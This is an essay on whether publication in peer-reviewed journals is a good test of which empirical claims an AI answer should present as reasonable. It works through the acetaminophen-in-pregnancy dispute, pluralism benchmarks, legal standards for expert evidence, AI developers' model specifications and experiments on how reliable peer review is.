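# Peer-reviewed publication as a test of which empirical claims an AI answer should treat as reasonable

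## Why an AI answer needs a test of reasonableness

In peer review, other researchers assess a manuscript before a journal or conference accepts it. The publication rule is a proposal to use peer review to filter the answers of AI systems such as chatbots. When asked a disputed factual question, the system would treat an empirical claim (one that observation can support or count against) as reasonable if it appears in the peer-reviewed literature. No AI developer appears to have adopted the rule as policy. The rule is one response to the problem of what a system should tell its users when they, or the experts they rely on, disagree. AI researchers usually discuss this problem under the name of pluralism.

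### A question with published studies on both sides

An AI might be asked whether taking acetaminophen in pregnancy raises a child's risk of autism or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Acetaminophen is the painkiller sold in the United States as Tylenol and known in Europe as paracetamol. About 65% of pregnant women take it at some point, according to an estimate given in *Many women and doctors dismiss Trump's Tylenol claim* (Howard, 2026). In September 2025 President Trump advised pregnant women not to take it, citing autism.

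He could cite a peer-reviewed paper. Prada, Ritz and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of the evidence on acetaminophen use and neurodevelopmental disorders*, reviewed 46 studies, all from peer-reviewed journals. They counted 27 that found a link between the drug and disorders such as autism and ADHD, 9 that found none, and 4 in which the children of women who took the drug did better. They also scored each study for risk of bias and reported that the higher-quality studies were more likely to show a link. They declined to pool the results into one estimate because the studies measured exposure and outcomes too differently. They still concluded that the evidence was consistent with an association, and wanted doctors to advise pregnant women to limit their use of the drug.

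In January 2026, D'Antonio, Flacco and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion in *Prenatal paracetamol exposure and child neurodevelopment*, published in a Lancet journal. Lisa Jones, a press officer at the London university that led the work, said it reviewed 43 studies and found no increase in risk. Much of the case rests on comparisons between siblings. A woman who takes a lot of acetaminophen may differ from one who takes none in her genes, health or circumstances, any of which might affect her child. Two children of the same mother share much of that background. If the drug itself did the harm, a child exposed to it in the womb should still fare worse than an unexposed sibling.

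The US health department did not change its position. According to CBS News' *No link between Tylenol use in pregnancy and autism or ADHD*, a spokesman replied that many experts had expressed concern, and he named Andrea Baccarelli, senior author of the 2025 review.

The conflict can even occur within a single paper. A Swedish study followed about 2.5 million children. According to the narrative review *Paracetamol in pregnancy*, the study's conventional analysis found that autism was 0.09 percentage points more common among children whose mothers had used the drug, but its comparison of siblings found no association. Prada and colleagues list this study twice in their table on ADHD, once for the whole population (where the rate of diagnosis was 7% higher among exposed children) and once for the siblings.

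Later work has mostly supported the sibling comparisons. CIDRAP's *Tylenol during pregnancy doesn’t increase risk of child’s autism or ADHD*, a report from a University of Minnesota research centre, describes a Hong Kong study that used sibling matching on 124,333 children for autism and 97,285 for ADHD and found no added risk of either. That study counted only prescriptions, so mothers who bought the drug over the counter could be recorded as unexposed, which would tend to blur a real difference if there were one. *The stronger the evidence, the weaker the link between prenatal acetaminophen* (Dolan, October 2026) reported on another review, in which the associations shrank as the reviewers narrowed the evidence to the best studies, though small ones remained in some analyses. Prada and colleagues had found the opposite pattern with study quality. On balance, the evidence leans against the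 drug as a cause, but the question isn't settled.

Suppose a pregnant woman with a fever asks a chatbot this question. The system could tell her there is no link, as the larger and more recent studies suggest, but then she would not learn that a published review urges caution. It could describe both reviews, but then she might think scientists are evenly split. It would also have to either include as one more view, or leave out, a bolder claim by Trump and his health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who said they believed Tylenol in pregnancy might be behind a rise in autism diagnoses. Whatever the system does, somebody has decided which claims belong in the answer, and it would be better to know how.

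### Overton pluralism

The most widely used vocabulary for this line comes from Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024). *Position*, their roadmap for pluralism in AI, sets out Overton pluralism as one aim, in which an AI presents all the reasonable answers to a question instead of picking one. The name comes from the "Overton window" of political science, the range of policies that the public regards as acceptable at a given time.

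Their definitions are short. A *correct* answer is one that somebody can conclusively verify, or with which the overwhelming majority of people from varied backgrounds would agree. A *reasonable* answer is one for which there is "suggestive, but inconclusive, evidence", or with which significant swaths of the population would agree. Developers may add restrictions from above, for safety for instance. The Overton window of a question *x* is then the set of all its reasonable answers:

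$$W(x) = \{\, y \in \mathcal{Y} \mid (x, y) \in \mathcal{R} \,\}$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of possible answers and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of question–answer pairs that count as reasonable. A model $\mathcal{M}$ is Overton-pluralistic if its output for each question $x$ is exactly the window, $\mathcal{M}(x) = W(x)$.

All the difficulty is in $\mathcal{R}$, because an answer can qualify through either evidence or popular agreement. This seems right for questions of value, since the number of people who hold a view is a fair reason to mention it. It is odd for empirical questions, because a claim could enter the window without new evidence if a press conference persuaded enough people. Trump offered no new evidence, yet CIDRAP mentions two papers which found that fewer pregnant women took the drug after hearing the claims, though some of those women may only have been being cautious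 without believing them.

That leaves evidence, which the definition requires to be at least suggestive but short of conclusive. It gives no method for deciding whether evidence is suggestive, such as how many studies are needed or whether a link that disappears among siblings still counts. The definition takes that judgement for granted, but researchers who have read much the same literature can disagree about it. Prada and colleagues would say that the evidence on acetaminophen is at least suggestive, while D'Antonio and colleagues would say that it does not support a link.

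Sorensen and colleagues sketch two ways to find the window in practice. One could survey a population, group the responses into candidate answers, and poll people on which candidates are reasonable, with a minimum level of support or some filter imposed from above. Alternatively, one could write a list of unreasonable answers and check whether a response contains any. Polling again measures agreement, and the filter and the list both need someone to have already decided what is unreasonable. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that panels of experts may be hard to scale, and that a badly drawn window can produce false balance, where a weak claim gets equal standing with a strong one. As a remedy, they suggest stating how much support each answer has, which they said the language models of 2024 did poorly.

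The publication rule is one way to test whether a claim is reasonable, though there are others, such as deferring to official bodies. Instead of judging whether the evidence is suggestive, a person or a program can look up whether the claim appears in a peer-reviewed paper. The rule is appealing because people other than the AI developer make the judgement, usually before anyone asks the system the question. Outsiders can also check the result, and announcing the claim at a press conference doesn't change it.

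On acetaminophen, the rule allows both the association that Prada and colleagues reported and the finding of no raised risk. The review by Prada and colleagues doesn't support the claim about rising diagnoses. They warn that population trends, which better diagnosis and greater awareness may influence, cannot establish that any single exposure, such as acetaminophen, is a cause. Someone who wanted the claim about rising diagnoses in the answer would have to find another paper that makes it.

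An AI answer can include a claim without endorsing it. American courts make a similar distinction with expert testimony. Varona (2026), in *2nd Circ. Denies Rehearing In Tylenol Autism Suits*, reports that a federal appeals court declined in October 2026 to reconsider its ruling that a trial court had improperly excluded expert testimony for families who blame Tylenol for autism and ADHD. The ruling concerns whether a jury may hear the testimony, and a jury that hears it could still find for the manufacturer. Likewise, passing the publication rule qualifies a claim for mention but doesn't settle how much weight it should get.

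### OvertonBench and questions of value

The publication rule is still needed, although a benchmark for Overton pluralism already exists. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, built OvertonBench from a study of 1,208 people chosen to resemble the US population. Each person took three questions from a pool of 60. They wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well the answers of eight language models represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. The researchers then grouped people who voted similarly and treated each group as holding one viewpoint. A model's answer covers a viewpoint if the people who hold it give the answer an average rating of at least 4.

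A question about gun control, for example, yielded six viewpoints. An answer that covered two of them would score 2/6, or 0.33, even if about two-thirds of the participants held those two (a second version of the score weights each viewpoint by its popularity). Across all the questions, the eight models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. Pooling the best of all eight raised the score to only 0.69 out of a possible 1.

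These results show a good deal about whose opinions get lost in AI answers, but they do not help with the acetaminophen question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues deliberately chose subjective questions on which people disagree about values, and avoided ones that depend on factual recall. Applied to the acetaminophen question, the same procedure would sort people into believers, doubters and undecided, and would score a model on whether each group felt represented. In the unweighted score, a group that took its view from a politician would count as much as one that had read the Swedish study.

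A similar benchmark in medicine has the same limit. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tests whether models, when explaining a clinical decision, discuss the values that favour each of two options before recommending one. They mostly do, with an average coverage of 0.86. But a model could discuss those values carefully and still be wrong about what a drug does to a fetus.

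### From manuscript to retraction

The publication rule depends on where a paper is in the publication process. Researchers write up a study as a manuscript, and many post it on a public server as a preprint, which anyone can read before any reviewer has assessed it. They also submit it to a journal or, in computer science, often to a conference that publishes papers. An editor may reject it immediately or send it to a few researchers in the field, who write reports and recommend acceptance, changes or rejection. The authors reply, sometimes with new analyses, and the editor decides. After a rejection, the authors can submit the same manuscript to another journal, and they usually do.

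OvertonBench itself appeared as a preprint in December 2025, and a revised version from March 2026 carries the heading of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. In the acknowledgements, its authors thank a colleague for running "rebuttal experiments", extra experiments for their reply to the reviewers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' abstract on the conference's website gives 1,209 participants, while the paper gives 1,208. This difference doesn't affect the findings, but anyone who applies a rule about "the published claim" will sometimes have to decide which version that is.

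A paper's status can also change after publication. If an error leaves the main result standing, the journal can issue a correction. The abstract by Prada and colleagues might be a candidate, because its counts of 27, 9 and 4 add up to 40, not 46, and it does not explain the other six. If an honest mistake or fraud makes the findings unreliable, the journal can retract the paper, which formally withdraws it but usually leaves the text online under a notice. So the publication rule can treat the same claim differently over time. It excludes the claim while the only source is a preprint, accepts it once a journal accepts the paper, and presumably excludes it again if the journal retracts the paper.

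### False admission and false exclusion

A rule like this can make a *false admission*, letting in a claim that the evidence does not support, or a *false exclusion*, keeping out a claim that the evidence does support. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes between covering the defensible viewpoints and including only defensible ones, and adds that the result depends on who judged them defensible.

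Both errors are failures to match the evidence, so anyone checking for them needs to assess the evidence independently of publication status. Otherwise the rule would count as correct by definition. A replication, which repeats a study with new data, can provide that independent evidence, as can a stronger design such as a comparison of siblings.

If the sibling studies are right, acetaminophen is probably a case of false admission. It may well be true that Swedish children whose mothers took acetaminophen receive slightly more autism diagnoses. But a worried reader will take this to mean that acetaminophen raises the risk of autism, and the comparison of siblings undercuts that causal claim. False exclusions are harder to illustrate, because a claim that no journal has published is harder to notice. The simplest case is a sound study that exists only as a preprint. The rule excludes its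 finding until a journal accepts it, even though acceptance by itself adds no evidence.

Neither error is always worse. A woman who wrongly believes that the drug causes autism may leave a fever untreated, and Howard cites doctors who warn that untreated fever can harm the fetus and raise the risk of miscarriage. But if Prada and colleagues are right, a system that left out their review would have withheld a warning from the people it was meant for. The two sides differ less in their practical advice than in their conclusions. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, which still supports using the drug, also recommends the lowest effective dose for the shortest necessary time.

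A stricter rule, such as requiring two independent papers for each claim, should admit fewer false claims but exclude more true ones, since a true finding often has only one paper behind it at first. It would still have admitted the claim of a link with acetaminophen, which 27 studies supported by Prada and colleagues' count.

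## Stating the rule precisely

So far, the rule has been that an empirical claim counts as reasonable if it appears in the peer-reviewed literature. This wording is imprecise. It leaves open whether an unpublished claim can also count as reasonable and whether publication in a single paper is enough. A claim can also "appear" in a paper written to refute it. Two developers could therefore both adopt the rule and build systems that give a pregnant woman different answers about acetaminophen.

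### Required, sufficient or presumed

Read literally, "if" makes publication sufficient for a claim to count as reasonable but implies nothing about unpublished claims. A rule that excludes nothing would be of little use as a filter, so most people would probably read it as "if and only if", which makes publication necessary as well. Making publication sufficient risks admitting unreasonable claims, and making it necessary risks excluding reasonable ones. A developer could adopt either condition without the other. If publication is only necessary, a published claim must still pass another test. If it is only sufficient, a claim can also qualify through other sources, such as official statistics.

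A publication requirement should also cover only claims that researchers test by collecting data, such as what causes a disease or how common it is. People don't look in journals to find out whether an appeals court reheard the Tylenol lawsuits, but a chatbot should still be able to answer that question.

Publication could also create a presumption that a claim is reasonable, which could be rebutted for a specific reason such as a retraction or a failed replication. Unpublished claims would be excluded unless there was a specific reason to include them. On acetaminophen, the 2025 review by Prada and colleagues would create a presumption in favour of a link, and the sibling comparisons would be the obvious grounds for rebutting it. The developer would have to judge whether that evidence was strong enough, which the rule was supposed to prevent. The presumption would still be useful, because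 a developer who left out a published claim would have to explain why, and outsiders could check the explanation.

### One paper, several papers or a review

Suppose that a claim is false: a drug has no effect at all on children's development, but researchers keep studying whether it does harm. They usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Half of that 5% lies in each direction, so each study has a 2.5% chance of seeming to show harm and a 2.5% chance of seeming to show a benefit. The chance that *n* independent studies all avoid a false finding of harm is 0.975 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that at least one of them reports harm is therefore

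$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - 0.975^{\,n}$$

If journals publish studies regardless of their results, this is also the chance that a one-paper rule admits the false claim. The table also gives the chance that at least two studies report harm, and the chance that the literature contains both a significant finding of harm and one of benefit.

| Studies of a drug with no effect | At least one finds harm | At least two find harm | At least one finds harm and another finds benefit |
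|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 22% | 2% | 5% |
| 20 | 40% | 9% | 15% |
| 50 | 72% | 36% | 51% |
| 100 | 92% | 72% | 85% |

The one-paper rule gets weaker as the literature grows, although more research should make a false claim easier to dismiss. By the 28th study, the rule is more likely than not to have admitted the false claim.

The rule can also admit both a claim and its denial. After 50 studies of a drug that does nothing, it would more likely than not allow an AI to present both "the drug harms children" and "the drug helps children" as reasonable. More often, the finding of harm will appear alongside papers that found no effect, because about 95% of the studies will find none. The rule only determines which claims an AI may mention, so admitting both sides doesn't make it contradictory. But when it admits every side of a heavily studied question, it no longer narrows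 the claims, and the AI needs another way to tell the user which side is stronger.

Requiring two papers only postpones the problem, because the two-paper rule is as weak at 100 studies as the one-paper rule is at 50. It also delays the acceptance of true claims. If each study has an even chance of detecting a real effect, a true claim has a 75% chance of passing the one-paper rule after two studies, but only a 25% chance of passing the two-paper rule. After five studies, the chances are 97% and 81%. The stricter rule therefore excludes true claims mostly on new questions, which have few studies.

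Requiring a minimum share of studies to support a claim works better than requiring a fixed number. If 20 studies test a false claim, the chance that a quarter or more support it by luck is about 1 in 9,000, and that chance falls further with more studies. But calculating the share requires finding all the studies, including those that found no effect.

All of this assumes that the studies are independent and unbiased and that each team runs only one analysis, but real literatures can fall far short of that. Prada and colleagues reviewed 46 studies of acetaminophen and counted 27 that found harm. If the drug did nothing and each study had a 2.5% chance of finding harm by luck, there should have been about one. Some of the 27 may not be statistically significant, but luck is still a poor explanation for so many. Either the drug has an effect or the studies share a flaw. The most likely flaw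 is the difference between mothers that the sibling comparisons are meant to remove. It would recur in every study that failed to correct for it, so requiring two papers, or even ten, would not protect against it.

A systematic review can do better, because the reviewers search for all the studies on a question by a method they state in advance and assess them together. A fluke is then only one study among many, and the reviewers can check whether the link holds in the better-designed studies. But requiring a systematic review wouldn't have settled the acetaminophen question, because there are reviews on both sides. Reviews also often take a year or more, so a new question may have several good studies and no review.

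### Testing a claim or mentioning it

Papers contain many claims that their authors never tested. Authors repeat earlier findings in introductions, speculate in discussion sections, and sometimes describe a claim in order to reject it. A program that only searched for a peer-reviewed paper mentioning both acetaminophen and the rise in autism diagnoses would find the review by Prada and colleagues, and might accept the claim that they warn against.

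In 1980 Jane Porter and Hershel Jick reported in a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that they had found only four well-documented cases of addiction among 11,882 hospital patients who had received a narcotic and had no history of addiction. In 2017 Pamela Leung and colleagues traced 608 later citations of the letter. About 72% used it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and most didn't note that Porter and Jick had looked only at people in hospital. Many peer-reviewed papers therefore contained the claim without having tested it, so a rule that counts mentions would have admitted the claim even if it required a hundred papers.

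The rule should therefore require that the paper report data or an analysis that could have gone against the claim. It should also require that the claim be no stronger than the paper's own conclusion. A paper that reports an association in Swedish children doesn't justify saying "acetaminophen causes autism", and a result in mice doesn't justify a claim about people. A chatbot could easily break this condition by accident if it paraphrases "was associated with" as "raises".

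This makes the rule harder to apply. A database search is enough to check whether a paper exists, but only a reader who understands the paper can decide whether its authors tested a given claim, and two such readers will sometimes disagree.

### How American judges and Wikipedia's editors chose

The US Supreme Court faced the same choice in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), another case about a drug taken in pregnancy. Two children with serious birth defects and their parents blamed Bendectin, a treatment for morning sickness. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies of over 130,000 patients, and no study had found that the drug caused malformations. The families' eight experts relied on animal and test-tube experiments, the drug's chemical structure, and new analyses of the published human data. A federal appeals court refused to consider the new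 analyses, partly because the experts had not published them or put them through peer review.

The Supreme Court rejected that approach. It held that the federal rules of evidence require a trial judge to ask whether an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid. The judge can consider whether the theory has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known error rate, and how widely scientists accept it. Justice Blackmun wrote that publication is not a "sine qua non" of admissibility, because some sound theories are too new, too particular or of too little interest to be published. He also thought that scrutiny by other scientists makes flaws more likely to be noticed. Publication therefore counts in an expert's favour in an American federal court, but it isn't sufficient for admissibility.

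Publication can still matter a lot. When the case went back to the appeals court in 1995, the judges again excluded the families' experts, partly because none of the experts had published his work on Bendectin in a scientific journal.

Chief Justice Rehnquist, who dissented in part, worried that the decision would turn judges into "amateur scientists". The same worry applies to any version of the publication rule looser than a simple lookup, because whoever uses it has to evaluate science. A chatbot's user usually hears only from the chatbot, without the opposing experts and cross-examination available to a judge.

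In their medical sourcing guideline, *Identifying reliable sources (medicine)*, Wikipedia's volunteer editors prefer review articles (especially systematic reviews), textbooks and the guidelines of major medical bodies. They discourage citing single studies for medical claims and tell editors not to use one to contradict a review. They make some allowance for an important single study, such as a large randomised trial with a surprising result, if the article makes clear that it is only one study. They also warn editors not to confuse a review with peer review, a mistake that anyone applying the publication rule could make.

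For Wikipedia, peer review is neither sufficient nor strictly required. Most single studies have passed it and still don't qualify, while a medical body's guideline can qualify without appearing in a journal. This strictness suits people who can't vouch for their own judgement, and Wikipedia forbids its editors to publish original analysis anyway. A language model can read and assess a study, as a judge tries to, but its audience is closer in size to Wikipedia's than to a judge's. This seems a good reason to start from something like Wikipedia's preference for reviews, and to treat publication as a presumption that strong evidence can overturn.

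### Consensus, public support and direct assessment

Expert consensus is the oldest alternative to the publication rule. Before *Daubert*, many American courts followed *Frye v. United States* (1923), which excluded the results of an early lie detector because scientists in the field didn't generally accept the method. A fluke result is unlikely to pass a consensus test, because a single paper seldom persuades a whole field. But the test can also reject a true claim for years. In 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published evidence in *The Lancet* that linked a bacterium to stomach ulcers, which most specialists then blamed on acid and stress. It was 1994 before an expert panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who carried the bacterium. A chatbot that followed the publication rule could have mentioned the bacterium a decade earlier.

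A consensus test also requires someone to decide whose agreement counts. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists and the US health department disagree about acetaminophen, and both are official bodies with doctors on staff.

Public support is a poor test of an empirical claim, but users have probably heard the claims that many people support. An answer that never mentions the president's warning may not help the woman who heard it on the news, so the answer might describe the warning to explain what the evidence shows, without presenting the warning as reasonable.

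In direct assessment, the system reads the studies and judges the strength of the evidence itself, without a proxy. Done well, this should beat all the other tests, since they are stand-ins for this judgement. But outsiders can't easily tell when the system has judged well, and a model with a consistent blind spot would repeat the same mistake to millions of people.

### What AI developers ask of their models

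Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, comes closest to direct assessment. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how it wants the models to behave, the company asks that Claude's uncertainty follow evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies, and that Claude disagree with experts when there is good reason to. Under this standard, a peer-reviewed paper is evidence with no special status, and Claude could call a published claim weak or an unpublished one convincing.

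Anthropic also generally prefers judgement to fixed rules. It grants that rules are more predictable and transparent and that violations are easier to spot, but says they fail in situations nobody foresaw. It also worries about what a model learns from a narrow rule, giving the example that a model trained always to recommend professional help on emotional topics might come to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. A model trained to make only claims backed by a paper might similarly learn that having a citation matters more than being right.

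Still, Anthropic thinks rules make sense where errors would have severe consequences, where individual judgement may not be robust, or where a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. Medical questions could meet the first two conditions. The risk of manipulation is a reason both for and against a publication rule. A determined user may be able to argue a model out of its judgement, but would find it harder to argue it out of checking whether a claim was published. However, anyone who knows that publication gets a claim into AI answers has a reason to get a bad paper published.

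On political topics, Anthropic relies more on consensus. Its *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) asks Claude to try to represent several perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking, and to stay factually accurate on every topic. So a published paper disputing a settled finding wouldn't by itself require Claude to present two sides. Anthropic doesn't define how much agreement counts as consensus.

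Anthropic built a test to check this, but it measures whether a model treats opposing political sides equally. Anthropic gave models 1,350 pairs of prompts that approached the same topic from opposite political sides, and an AI grader compared the two responses for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Equal treatment is reasonable for two essays on tax policy, but some of the prompts ask what research supports a position. If the research mostly favours one side, an accurate model should offer weaker evidence for the other, and the grader could mark it down for that.

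OpenAI mixes several tests. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, a public description of intended model behaviour, OpenAI asks for evidence-based information from reliable sources on factual questions, with emphasis on the positions that have the "strongest scientific support". Where there are several perspectives, the model should describe the significant ones and give each attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence are also the two routes into the Overton window that Sorensen and colleagues describe, but OpenAI uses them to decide how much space a view gets. In this passage, OpenAI doesn't say which takes priority when they conflict, as when a popular claim has little evidence behind it. It also doesn't make peer review a test of whether a source is reliable.

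A strict publication rule might conflict with another part of the same document, where OpenAI tells its models not to steer users towards an agenda, including through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". A developer who excluded every unpublished claim would have to argue that the omission follows a neutral standard. That argument is easier to make for a claim about a drug's effects than for a moral view, which no journal could settle.

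OpenAI has since revised the document. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 update mainly added principles for teenage users, and the August 2026 update clarified, among other things, how models should handle false or unsupported premises. OpenAI announced no change to the standard for scientific evidence in either summary, but applying the clarification about premises also requires such a standard. Suppose a user says that Tylenol causes autism and asks what she should take for a fever instead. The model would treat her premise as supported if one paper reporting an association were enough, but would correct her if claims could be no stronger than the paper's own conclusion.

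If OpenAI adopted the publication rule, it would probably make it a default. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) separates hard rules, which users and developers can't override, from defaults, which they can. Hard rules mostly concern serious harm and illegality. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can change, so that a shift in factual stance is visible. For grey areas, OpenAI prefers lists of considerations to a "single mechanical rule". It also says that explicit policies can make up for limits in a model's intelligence, though this is becoming less true over time. On that view, the case for a publication rule rests partly on how badly models judge studies and should weaken as they improve, but outsiders would still need to be able to check the result.

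A company that builds a medical app on one of these models can, without waiting for the developer, instruct the model to answer only from peer-reviewed reviews or give it a search tool that returns nothing else. OpenAI may be moving in this direction too. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a third-party feed of product announcements, has an entry dated November 2026 on healthcare versions of OpenAI's models, some of which can search a "dedicated medical evidence index" and cite what they find. If the entry is accurate, whoever chooses the contents of that index is already deciding which published claims the model can find there.

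## Finding out what peer review checks

The publication rule relies on the work of a few reviewers, however a developer words it. Reviewers see the text, tables and figures, and usually any appendices. They seldom see the raw data, code or laboratory records, and they hardly ever repeat the work. A reviewer of the Swedish acetaminophen study could question how the researchers compared siblings, but would not normally have the children's health records to check the result. Reviewers also can't easily tell an invented table from a real one, and editors have long said that they never intended peer review to catch fraud.

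Reviewers also have little time. In a trial at the BMJ, a British medical journal, they spent an average of just under two hours on a paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016). On the 2021 review form for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, reviewers could call themselves "fairly confident" in their assessment while stating that they had not carefully checked the mathematics or other details (form reprinted in Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023).

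Reviewers miss even errors that a reader could find in the manuscript. Psychologists usually report a test statistic next to the p-value they calculated from it, so anyone can redo the calculation. Yet *The present and future of peer review* (2025) reports that 18% of the statistical results in psychology journals were wrong. It also says that editors struggle to find reviewers qualified to judge every part of a paper. Reviewers also missed that the counts in Prada and colleagues' abstract leave out six studies.

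### Planting errors in manuscripts

Several research teams have planted errors in manuscripts to see how many the reviewers would report. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that the BMJ was about to publish, introduced eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two, and *The Peer Review Process* (2024) notes that none of them found more than five. The trial mainly tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote a paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither change helped them find more errors.

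In the same year, William Baxt and colleagues reported a similar experiment at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. They wrote a fictitious paper with 10 major and 13 minor errors and sent it to 262 reviewers, who missed about two-thirds of the major ones. Sixty-eight percent of the reviewers failed to notice that the paper's conclusions did not follow from its results.

The largest of these experiments also tested training. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, randomly assigned 607 BMJ reviewers to a face-to-face course, a self-taught package or no training. All of them received the same three papers during the study, each with nine major errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, and training made little difference.

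The reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other error. In a randomised trial, chance should decide which patients get the treatment. Otherwise, healthier patients may end up in the treatment group and make the treatment look better than it is. This flaw can invalidate a paper's main claim. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected the papers noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject them.

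In all three experiments, the average reviewer found between a quarter and a third of the serious errors. This figure probably understates how well reviewers judge a bad paper. One of the BMJ's reviewers wrote to Times Higher Education that their report had listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable and offered a fuller list. That report would have scored three errors out of eight, although an editor needs only one fatal flaw to reject a paper. In Baxt's experiment, only about 7% of the reviewers recommended accepting the fictitious paper.

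A paper with a single serious flaw is harder to stop. If three reviewers work independently and each has a 30% chance of noticing the flaw, the chance that all three miss it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. The real figure is probably higher, because some flaws are much easier to notice than others. For example, if reviewers notice a third of serious flaws 60% of the time and the rest only 15% of the time, the average is still 30%, but 43% of the flaws escape all three.

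If the authors leave the flaw in and keep trying new journals, each of which sends the paper to three new reviewers and accepts it whenever they all miss the flaw, the chance of acceptance within three attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.7^3)^3 \approx 72\%$$

Many authors would correct the flaw after the first rejection if they could. But only the acceptance counts under the publication rule, and a chatbot looking up the paper usually can't tell that two other journals rejected it.

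### Sending one paper to two committees

NeurIPS has twice tested whether its decisions depend on who reviews the paper. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first test as programme chairs in 2014 and revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 26%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

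The second test, in 2021, covered 882 papers and produced almost the same result. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on 203 papers (23%), and that one committee rejected 50.6% of the papers the other accepted. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same overall rate, would have disagreed on 35% of the papers and rejected 77% of each other's choices. The reviewers did better than chance, but an author could reasonably think luck had played a large part.

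This doesn't mean that half of the accepted papers were wrong. NeurIPS reviewers also judge whether work is original and important, and two competent people can differ about that while agreeing that every number is right. Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much of the disagreement came from personal opinion by splitting each score into three parts:

$$y_{i,j} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{i,j}$$

Here $y_{i,j}$ is the score that reviewer *j* gave paper *i*, $f_i$ is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, $b_j$ is how generous the reviewer is in general, and $\epsilon_{i,j}$ is that reviewer's own opinion of the paper. The variance of the shared quality was 1.28 and that of personal opinion was 1.27, so about half of the variation in scores was opinion after the chairs corrected for generosity.

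Sometimes the committees did disagree about correctness. In 2021 the organisers asked senior members of the committees about the papers that had split them. In 48% of the answers, the members said the paper was a borderline case with no real disagreement. In other cases one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed. The organisers rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because of flaws they considered fatal. These were a small share of the 203 disagreements, but they would have been published if the committee that accepted them had been the only one to review them. The experiment also can't show how many flaws both committees missed.

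Counting only the most prestigious venues would make a publication rule stricter, but at NeurIPS greater selectivity would have made the outcome more arbitrary. In 2021 each committee picked about 3% of the papers for a talk or other special attention. If the conference had accepted only those, one committee would have rejected 89% of the papers the other accepted. One reason is that the organisers chose these papers partly for their broad interest, which has little to do with whether a claim is true.

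Rejection is weak evidence against a paper too. Cortes and Lawrence searched for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found 427 published elsewhere, many at other leading conferences. One rejected paper was later cited more than all but two of the accepted ones. Reviewers' scores had no relation to later citations among accepted papers and a weak one among rejected papers. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations measure influence rather than truth, as the Porter and Jick letter on opioids shows, so these findings support only a modest claim about accuracy.

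Conference reviewing is also more hurried than reviewing at many journals, where authors may revise a paper several times before the editor decides. But Beygelzimer and colleagues cite studies that found reviewers in other fields often disagreed too.

### The case for peer review

None of these experiments compared peer-reviewed papers with unreviewed ones. In a direct test, a journal would publish a random half of its submissions without review and then check which half held up better. Journals have understandably been reluctant to try this.

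The best-known search for such evidence came from Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews on health care. Jefferson, Rudin and colleagues (2007), in *Editorial peer review for improving the quality of reports of biomedical studies*, found 28 studies that compared different ways of handling submissions. Most of the good ones tested the effect of hiding the names of authors or reviewers, and only one small study had tested whether peer review is valid. They concluded that little empirical evidence showed that peer review ensures the quality of biomedical research, but warned against treating this as evidence that it doesn't work. Their search ended in 2004, but Boudreau (2026) still describes the causal research as limited in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, which brings together randomised experiments at journals, conferences and funding agencies.

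The Cochrane reviewers did find some evidence, from only two studies, that peer review makes papers more readable and improves the quality of reporting. In the better-known study, Steven Goodman and colleagues in 1994 compared 111 manuscripts before and after peer review and editing at the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. The manuscripts improved on 33 of 34 measures. Some of the largest gains were in how authors discussed their study's limitations and how strongly they worded their conclusions.

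If the publication rule lets an AI present a claim no more strongly than the paper does, the rule depends on how carefully the authors worded their conclusion. A reviewer who makes them replace "causes" with "is associated with" improves later AI summaries of the paper, even if the reviewer never checked a number.

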